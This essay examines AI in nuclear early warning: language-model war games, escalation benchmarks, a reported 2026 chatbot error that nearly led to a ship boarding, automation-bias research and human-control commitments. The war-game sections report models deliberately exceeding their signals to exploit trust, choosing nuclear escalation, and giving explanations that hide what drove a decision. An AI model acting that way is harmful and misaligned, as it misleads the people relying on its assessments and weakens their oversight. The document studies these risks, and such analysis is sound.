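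Once a missile is in the air, software can give the president more time to decide only by shortening the steps before the president hears about it. On Blair's timetable, warning teams report about three minutes after a satellite detects the launch. Software that gave an equally reliable answer in five seconds would add almost three minutes to the roughly seven that the president has to decide. That would be a large gain, but the teams now use those minutes to judge whether the warning is real. If the software is less reliable than they are, the president would have more time to decide but would be relying on a less reliable warning.

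Strategic warning could save far more time. Software could also widen the search by watching for changes outside the few countries on which analysts have to concentrate. Balakrishnan and colleagues see particular promise in using it to track indicators of conflict and work out what might follow a sudden shock, especially in regions that intelligence agencies usually neglect.

However, forecasts made further in advance tend to be vaguer. In the same report, models that score a country's general instability forecast years ahead, while those that predict where a particular event will happen forecast only days or weeks ahead. A specific forecast of an invasion four months in advance would be unusually good, which is another reason to want to see Rhombus's full record.

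It is also hard to predict how leaders would use the time. McChrystal told The National that clear indicators put decision-makers in a harder position "because they can't dodge it". Balakrishnan and colleagues worry instead that leaders who hear of a danger early will think it can wait. They also write that earlier warning would give leaders more time to "pre-empt" crises. A government might do that through diplomacy or aid, which would do little harm if the forecast was wrong, or by attacking first. In the 30-year example, a government that attacked because of an alert would have a 92% chance of hitting a country that had not been about to attack.

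## Language models that read an opponent in simulated nuclear crises

Software that forecasts wars or tracks aircraft can use political context only if engineers first turn it into data, and several writers conclude from this that machines cannot judge intent. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can take in this context as ordinary text, so the question is how well it uses that context.

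### The argument that machines lack context

Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) bases its argument on the American strategist John Boyd's account of how people make decisions in a fight: they observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means interpreting what they have observed using their culture, experience and organisational habits. Johnson thinks AI that lacks this political, cultural and organisational background is no substitute for human judgement in war. CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) uses Petrov's decision as a warning about relying on machines. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London argued in 2018 that AI was ill-suited to tasks that require empathy and an understanding of context.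 Payne thought that AI programmed to treat governments as rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

Johnson published his article a few months before chatbots came into wide use, and the part about access to context is now out of date. A language model's training text includes histories, speeches and military doctrine, and users can give it a briefing on the crisis at hand. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models to advise various governments. In a sample they reviewed by hand, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

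Johnson also objects that data on nuclear war is sparse and that AI may do badly in situations without precedent, and these objections are harder to answer. RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, also points to the secrecy of nuclear operations. A model trained on public text may have learned more about Cold War theory than about how nuclear forces operate today. It might also quote the right doctrine and then give an answer that doesn't follow it.

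### How Payne's experiment worked

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models judge an opponent. GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Newer models have since superseded all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

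The two fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 warheads and better technology, while State Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each model received a profile of its own leader, a comparison of the two sides' forces, an intelligence assessment of the opponent, and one of seven crisis scenarios. Four of the scenarios had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Beta's intelligence assessment rates confidence as high for Alpha's technical capabilities but only moderate for Alpha's intentions.

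On every turn, each model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the opponent's credibility, including whether recent signals had matched actions and whether the opponent carried out its threats. It also rated its own ability to forecast.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and gave a level of confidence.
3. It issued a signal declaring what it would do, then privately chose an action, which could be different. It had to explain how the action fitted its forecast.

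The program passed the text from each step to the next. Each player had to commit to a move before seeing the other's signal or action. Players could see the opponent's last five turns, and reminders of major betrayals stayed visible for longer.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender through protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The program gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only a description of the action. It used the numbers to divide territory, and a player that gained enough territory won.

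Payne also added accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the player whose action had changed learned that this was an accident.

### How well the models forecast each other

| Model making the forecast | Average error, in points | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low | Average bias |
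|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | 6 points too high |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | 43 points too low |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | 55 points too high |

Payne describes the forecasts as generally accurate, but the scale makes this hard to judge. He counts a forecast within 50 points as exact. Comprehensive sanctions score 30 and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so a forecast of sanctions would count as exact even if the opponent launched the assault. But neighbouring nuclear actions can be 150 points apart. Comparing the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move, would make their accuracy easier to judge.

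Claude judged GPT-5.2 correctly in a game without a deadline. On turn 25, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had bluffed twice about nuclear weapons and kept doing less than it had signalled. Claude treated GPT-5.2 as a habitual bluffer and won all three of their open-ended games.

In a game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude made much the same inference and was wrong. On turn 11, when it was close to total victory, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a recent nuclear threat and that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". It predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities and won the game.

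The evidence about GPT-5.2's past behaviour was similar in both games, but GPT-5.2's situation was different. A losing player can hold back and hope to recover later if there is no deadline, but it will almost certainly lose if it holds back close to one. Claude had the information it needed, including the deadline and the score, and its assessment included the possibility that desperation might override GPT-5.2's restraint. However, it gave more weight to GPT-5.2's record.

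GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with deadlines. The games with deadlines also used different crises, so Payne cannot be sure how much of the change the deadlines caused. GPT-5.2's opponents could not look up other games, so they would have had to work out from the rules how a player facing defeat was likely to act, which is the sort of reasoning that inverse planning formalises.

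Some of the models' descriptions of each other also drew heavily on their briefings, although Payne writes that these descriptions "emerged organically". In one of his examples, GPT-5.2 describes Gemini's leadership as erratic, with a dangerously high tolerance for risk. GPT-5.2 wrote this on turn 3 and cited the opponent's leadership profile. The intelligence assessment had already called Beta's leader erratic and his risk tolerance "dangerously high", so GPT-5.2 was repeating a judgement of intent from its context.

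Payne could check the models' forecasts against what the opponent did next, but he had no such check on their readings of motive. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signalled to poor self-control. Payne calls this projection, which is close to the mirror-imaging that misled American officials about Soviet fears in 1983. He thinks Claude went beyond its signals on purpose, but his evidence is Claude's pattern of moves and its written reasons, and neither proves that GPT-5.2 was wrong.

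Forecasting another model is probably easier for a language model than forecasting a foreign government. The two models have learned from much of the same text, choose from the same list of actions, and have an accurate record of each other's recent moves. A government can conceal what it does or choose an option that nobody listed, and its ministers and generals may disagree. However, an analyst of a real government may have decades of behaviour to study instead of a few turns. Researchers could find out how much easier it is for models to forecast each other by having the models also forecast human players in the same game.

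### Signals and deception

GPT-5.2's actions came within 50 points of its signals 75% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. At low levels of escalation, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals, but when it chose actions between 200 and 500 points, it went beyond its signal 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as building trust to exploit it later. Claude's opponents did not adapt, although the pattern was visible in the record of past turns.

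A false signal could affect only the sender's reputation in later turns, because each player saw its opponent's signal and action together, after making its own move. Gemini exceeded its signals about as often as it fell short of them, which could mean that it was deliberately unpredictable or that its signals had little to do with its choices. Claude's more regular pattern is better evidence of a strategy.

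Payne's most dramatic example of deception is weaker than it looks. He reports that in a crisis over the survival of the government, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then on turn 19 signalled and chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 had exploited its reputation for not following through, but its signal on that turn was honest. Gemini seriously misread GPT-5.2, forecasting a conventional mobilisation.

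Accidents happened in 86% of the games. An opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate move that went further than the player had signalled. Besides the move itself, the opponent had only the word of the player who made it, and that player had a reason to call any unpopular move an accident. A warning crew has the same problem telling an unauthorised missile launch from a deliberate one.

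### How far the models escalated

A player can forecast its opponent perfectly and still choose war, so escalation needs to be assessed separately from forecasting. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the models as threatening nuclear strikes in 95% of games. Payne writes at one point that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, but he counts every action at or above the level of a limited strike, and two of the higher actions are threats. The share of games with an actual strike may therefore be lower.

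All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule escalated a less extreme move by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming.

The scoring partly explains these results. The player that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and territory decided most games, so concessions would usually have made a player's position worse. The players also faced none of the consequences that a nuclear war would have for a real leader. The escalation figures are therefore a poor guide to what the same models would advise in a real crisis. They are better evidence that the models' behaviour depends on the situation, since GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 points in open-ended games to 200 in games with a deadline.

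### Changes of wording, country and language

Research on language models in war games began with models that are now out of date. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run several invented countries. In one game, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack after a rival acquired nuclear weapons, which it described in its written reasoning as a threat to its security. Like the KGB's computer model, it inferred a threat directly from a rival's capability. GPT-4-Base, a version not trained to act as a chatbot, justified one nuclear attack partly by noting that many countries have nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, Shrivastava and colleagues found in the same year that models' decisions in a military crisis changed when researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again.

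Newer models still do this. In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published answers from eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Newer versions have superseded at least the Claude, Gemini, GLM and GPT models. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios, 76 of which concern escalation. In those 76, the model recommends one of five actions, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

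All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. The answers were less erratic than this suggests, since a model that gave its most common answer to each prompt 85% of the time would give it five times in a row on about 44% of prompts. More worryingly, the five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option for 24% of prompts, so an officer who asked only once would have no sign that the next answer might be different.

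The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be appropriate, because some states do rely more on nuclear threats. The result concerns the government receiving advice, so it does not show how the models would judge North Korea as an adversary. But a model that associates a country with nuclear threats might assign them a higher prior probability when interpreting that country's behaviour. This would help if the association came from the country's record, but not if it came from the tone of English-language news.

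The researchers also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. The benchmark has no answer key, so it can show that an answer changed but not which version was right.

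In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the model's side was already winning and had no need to strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and none in Japanese. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

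Touchent then told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. The table gives the share of runs in which it launched.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. The instruction also had a large effect, because the same English prompt without it produced launches in only 40% of runs. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries more associations with the victims of nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it against the training data.

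The opponent in this game was helpless, so its intentions made no difference to the best move. The results still matter for intent inference, because a model that weighs harm to people differently in two languages might also weigh evidence differently. Operators could always use the same wording and language, but this would make the answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Asking in several ways and reporting how much the answers vary would be more informative.

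### Whether an alarm is real

Most of these tests have a model decide what a government should do, and hardly any have it judge whether a warning is true. Payne's first-strike crisis comes fairly close to testing the latter. According to the briefing, intelligence agencies have "high confidence" that the opponent is about to launch a massive nuclear attack, and the side that strikes first will probably survive. Both players apparently received this briefing. If so, both warnings were false when the game began, because neither player had yet decided anything.

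Playing against Gemini, Claude opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It pointed out that part of its briefing gave only moderate confidence in intelligence about the opponent, and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it feared. On turn 4 it suggested that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, which was a good reading of the situation. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4, interpreting its opponent's repeated final warnings as cover for preparations to strike. The fear had some basis, since according to Gemini's account GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons by then.

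The crisis has two faults as a test of early warning. The briefing contains no sensor data that a model could compare with the intelligence. It also states that failing to strike first means certain destruction, so a model can reach the cautious answer only by going against its instructions.

An experiment for an undergraduate thesis tested Petrov's question more directly. It presented 113 people and two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with five invented crises involving North Korea. For each crisis, participants saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch, and decided whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. In the final crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

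| Who decided | Struck without the AI assessment | Struck with it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0 of 10 runs | 4 of 10 runs |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |

When given only the indicators, both models avoided a needless strike every time. A confident but wrong assessment changed many of their decisions, as it did people's. This suggests that using one model to check another may be a weak safeguard. People who had already seen the AI system make an obvious mistake struck only 9.1% of the time. Most of the participants had no relevant expertise, and ten runs per condition is very few. The experiment also didn't test the same advice coming from a person, so participants may have been deferring to apparent expertise rather than to a machine in particular.

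AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never hand over a nuclear decision to AI or blindly follow its advice. The first claim seems right, but an AI assessment could still mislead a leader if it had already persuaded the officers who delivered it. Payne and Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, warn in TechSpot that commanders might rely more on AI when time is short, as in a missile alert.

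There is little evidence on how models compare with experts. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated US-China crisis, with no nuclear options. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Payne adds that the models failed to take meaningful account of differences between opponents, which is a serious weakness in judging intent. Those models are now out of date, and there appears to be no public comparison of current models with trained warning officers.

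### Whether the written reasons drive the answer

Language models can explain their answers in words, for example by citing evidence that a threat is a bluff. These explanations help an analyst check an inference about intent only if they reflect what produced the answer.

The thesis experiment gives a reason to doubt the model's explanations. GPT-3.5 never struck when it had only the indicators. When it struck after seeing the AI assessment, five of its nine explanations didn't mention the assessment and described the indicators themselves as high-risk. An officer reading one of those five would have looked for the problem in the indicators instead of the assessment.

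Payne thinks the reasoning in his games influenced the decisions, because each model had to write its assessment and forecast before choosing an action. Claude's actions also matched its stated reluctance to go beyond threatening a strategic attack. But he also found inconsistencies. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 accurately described its worsening position and then chose restraint anyway. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat.

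Touchent found that moral language in Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning was strongly associated with restraint in the English runs of the game the model was already winning. The model launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the other 17. This does not show that the moral language caused the restraint, because the model produced the reasoning and the decision together.

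Researchers could directly test whether a model's assessment of its opponent affects the forecast by editing the assessment before passing it on. If changing "the opponent is bluffing" to "the opponent is serious" made no difference to the forecast, the assessment would do little to explain it.

Researchers could use a similar method to test early warning. Current models and trained officers would estimate the probability of attack for the same set of invented alarms, some caused by an attack and some false. The researchers would then change one fact at a time, such as the number of missiles or whether an exercise was under way, and compare the change in each estimate with the change that Bayes' rule requires.

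## The Chinese ship report of 2026 and the rules on human control

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship. They called off the operation when officials discovered that an analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on four anonymous sources, and other news accounts mostly repeat what those sources said.

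### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The analyst worked for a special operations command and asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Officers were used to trusting that format, which apparently made the chatbot's answer look like ordinary analysis.

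Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that officials "dug deeper into the report" just before the operation and found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst found it, but this looks like a misreading of CNN's sentence.

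None of these accounts explains why the officials checked the report. If the military always traces a report back to its sources before boarding a foreign ship, the check worked, though very late. But if one officer happened to be suspicious, a less curious one might have let the boarding go ahead. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before.

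CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not report the ship's destination either. It is also not known whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not reply to CNN. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) reports that an official later said the department was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, but would not discuss particular reports or alleged plans. The Chinese government had not commented by then. The Pentagon would probably have given the same answer whether or not the story was true, so its refusal is hardly evidence either way.

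One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, agrees and complains that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary disasters to pay attention to a real one. A boarding would have been a serious provocation, but China might have responded with only a protest. The claim about war is one person's estimate of what Beijing would have done, so it is also a judgement of intent.

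### What the cargo was and what it was for

The chatbot was wrong about a physical fact, which a boarding party could have checked by opening the containers. But calling something a component of a nuclear weapons programme also means inferring its purpose, because many of the parts such a programme needs have civilian uses. Uranium enrichment plants use vacuum pumps, for example, and so do many ordinary factories.

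Suppose, in an invented case, that there is a 70% chance that a chatbot has correctly identified a ship's cargo as a certain kind of pump, and that 30% of shipments of these pumps in the region go to weapons programmes. Suppose also that the cargo is harmless if the identification is wrong. The chance that the ship is supplying a weapons programme is then 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. An officer who saw only the 70% figure might mistake it for that chance.

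Correcting the identification was enough to stop the operation in 2026. If the chatbot had been right about the material, somebody would still have had to work out who would use it, for what, and whether the Chinese government had approved the shipment or a private company was smuggling it. That last question would matter a great deal to how Washington should respond.

The officials had time to look into the report, whereas a president facing a missile attack would have only minutes. A cargo ship takes days to cross a sea, and the navy could have followed it while analysts rechecked the manifest.

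### Automation bias and its opposite

Psychologists divide the errors caused by automation bias into errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. The analyst made an error of commission by following the chatbot's wrong answer.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested how an automated aid affected students' performance in a simulated flight task. Students who monitored the instruments without the aid responded correctly to 97% of events. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to mention. They also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted them.

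Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to national security. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary, and could revise their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This pattern is worrying for an organisation that has just given its staff chatbots, since many staff will know only a little about AI. However, the participants were members of the public, and trained analysts may behave differently.

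Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 80% and 20% of the time. All of them could see the scan, whereas a commander who reads an intelligence report usually has only the conclusion.

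In a newer trial, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors trained in using AI a set of cases to diagnose with advice from a language-model chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in some of the advice. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The training evidently did not protect them fully, although the trial was small and could not show how they would have done without it. The undergraduate thesis with invented North Korean crises suggests a similar problem in nuclear decisions.

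People also reject machine advice that is correct. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared how professional radiologists used AI predictions with what Bayes' rule would require. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. AI predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, but information about the patient's history did. This partly supports the view that people are most useful when they have context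 the machine lacks.

A warning centre therefore cannot solve the problem by telling its officers to be more sceptical of the software, because they would dismiss more true alarms as well as more false ones. Officers need some way to tell true alarms from false ones.

### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The promises differ in whether they cover only the decision to use the weapons or also the information a leader uses to make that decision.

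| Commitment | What people are to control | Does it cover assessments? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes, because of "informing" |
| American, British and French working paper for the UN, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Yes, though it does not mention AI |
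| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Not expressly |

The act for 2025 also sets a more general policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The policy mentions how weapons function and how orders are validated, but not the warnings that come before an order. A bill introduced in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred federal money for launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control. It also dealt with launches rather than warnings, and it expired without becoming law.

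It has been hard to get the broader wording adopted. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI contained the phrase "informing and executing", but that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. A promise about the final decision is easier to make because no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine, whereas a promise about everything that informs it could apply to much of a country's intelligence system.

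Officials have since restated the general principle but have not made it more specific. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" but remain subordinate to human authority. He clearly expected AI to influence what commanders know. A senior official told Politico that the administration supported human control over nuclear weapons. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by Futurism from the same coverage, said that as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in NC3.

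Messmer proposes extending the agreement between Biden and Xi to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make the same promise separately if they cannot agree on a joint statement. This would be worth doing, but it would not change assessments.

Even the broadest wording might not have prevented an error like the one about the ship. None of these commitments applied to that operation, which did not involve nuclear weapons. But people were in control at every stage: an analyst asked the question, read the answer and sent the report, and commanders decided to act on it. The operation would have met a requirement for "a human in the loop" if that means only that a person must approve each step.

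### False confidence

John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had described this kind of failure in September 2025. He thinks the agreement on launch decisions draws attention away from the less understood danger that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. The AI need not be part of the nuclear system. A chatbot that an analyst uses for an ordinary purpose might affect an assessment, which then feeds into others that reach people who do not know AI was involved.

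The ship report followed much the same route, but it led to a boarding party. Reports probably take this route more often now. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification. CNN's sources said different parts of the government use different tools under different safety rules, with no single standard for verifying the results.

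Some of Shanahan's other claims are less well supported. He wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems. This is hard to reconcile with the machine-learning filter that Northrop Grumman was developing for the missile-warning satellites in 2024, unless he meant only systems that support the launch decision itself. He also considered language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. They have improved since, but the ship incident happened several months later, and without knowing which chatbot the analyst used, nobody outside the military can tell whether a better one would have avoided the mistake.

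Checking the machine's facts would not remove the danger described in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026). Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, a security researcher, argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if it launches nothing, recommends no strike and makes no error. In their hypothetical example, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving during a military exercise, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation. Unlike in the ship report, where the chatbot got the facts wrong, the mistake here is a person's misreading of intent.

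Slovic and Lin's evidence is about how people weigh consequences. In a survey, nearly 3,000 American adults imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win by fighting on or end sooner by destroying a city with a nuclear weapon. The strike was supported by 31.6% of participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of a separate group told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

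Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but the share who supported either strike rose to 40%, apparently because killing 100,000 people now looked moderate by comparison. The experiment gives good evidence that accurate information does not guarantee a sensible choice. It gives no direct evidence about AI, because none of the information came from a machine and the participants were choosing a policy rather than judging a warning.

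### The case for using AI in assessment

None of this shows that warning centres would be safer without AI. The KGB officers who reported on blood drives and the crew of the Vincennes misjudged intent with no chatbot involved. If software makes fewer mistakes than the people it assists, keeping it out would allow mistakes that it could have prevented.

Agahi suggests that AI could sort satellite and radar data during a crisis, when there may be more of it than analysts can get through. It could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, and look for unusual patterns in the readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Checking for faulty sensors would be valuable because many false alarms began with a technical fault. In June 1980 even a simple program could have detected that the command posts were displaying different numbers of missiles. Shanahan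 agrees that better early warning could make the nuclear balance more stable, though he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits where AI speeds up launch decisions or reduces human involvement in them.

Military officials add that the United States cannot let China or another adversary get ahead. This is a better argument for using AI where speed matters, such as steering interceptors, than for judging why a ship is carrying certain goods. In the 2026 case, an answer a day later would have been soon enough.

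Agahi also warns against relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them, and cites the 28 February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. The US military used AI to identify potential targets in that war, but this alone does not show that AI selected the school.

The uses Agahi describes are mostly sensor-only classification. The case is weaker for assessments of intent, which are much harder to test.

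### Safeguards for machine-made assessments

Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support planning for nuclear options. Disclosure takes little effort, and it would have given the commanders in 2026 a reason to examine the report more closely. But if most reports eventually involve some AI, perhaps only for formatting, readers will learn very little from a label that appears on all of them. Disclosing which statements came from a model and whether anyone has confirmed them would be more useful.

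A report can also show its sources so that readers can check them. An officer who compared the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest might have found the error in minutes. But showing the model's reasons without the underlying data could make matters worse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right.

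Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help either. In another flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that crews of two were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions. Training about automation bias reduced those errors but did not help people notice what the automation had missed.

The second person probably has to work separately. Suppose a reviewer who starts from the raw data catches 70% of wrong reports. Two such reviewers working independently would miss only 9%. If the second reads the first one's conclusion beforehand, and as a result catches only 20% of the errors the first missed, together they would miss 24%. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a related idea by making people stop and think before relying on an AI system's advice, for example by deciding for themselves first. This reduced reliance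 on wrong advice, but participants liked those designs least, so a busy office might soon stop using them.

Rules could also require analysts to state alternative explanations, as the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended after the Soviet war scare. For the ship, an obvious alternative was that it carried ordinary industrial equipment. Slovic and Lin's survey suggests a possible drawback. If a nuclear strike looks moderate when a more destructive option is added, an alarming explanation might also look cautious next to a more alarming one. A probability next to each explanation would give readers another basis for judging it.

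These safeguards are easier to apply if the report separates observations from inferences. The table shows how an analyst might have set out the invented case of the vacuum pumps.

| Question | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What does the manifest list? | "Industrial pumps" | Shipping document, seen by the analyst |
| What are they? | A type that enrichment plants can use (70%) | Chatbot's identification, unconfirmed |
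| What are they for? | A weapons programme (21%) or civilian industry (79%) | Inferred from past shipments |
| Does the exporter's government know? | Unknown | No evidence |
| What would settle it? | The manufacturer's part number, then the buyer's identity | Not yet requested |

A commander who read this would probably ask for the part number before sending aircraft. The format would not help if the analyst copied the chatbot's guesses into every row, and the percentages would be no more reliable than the data on past shipments.

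In 1980, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders to check computer-generated missile warnings against direct sensor data. The Joint Chiefs could extend that order to inferred intent, so that no estimate of an adversary's plans, even a high-confidence one, would count as one of the two confirmations that dual phenomenology requires. Officers could still use such an estimate as a reason to check further or to wait.

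The president would find it harder to keep a satellite detection separate from the software's estimate of intent. If an adviser reported a detection and then a high probability of hostile intent, the president might think that two sources agreed, even if the software had based its estimate partly on that same detection.
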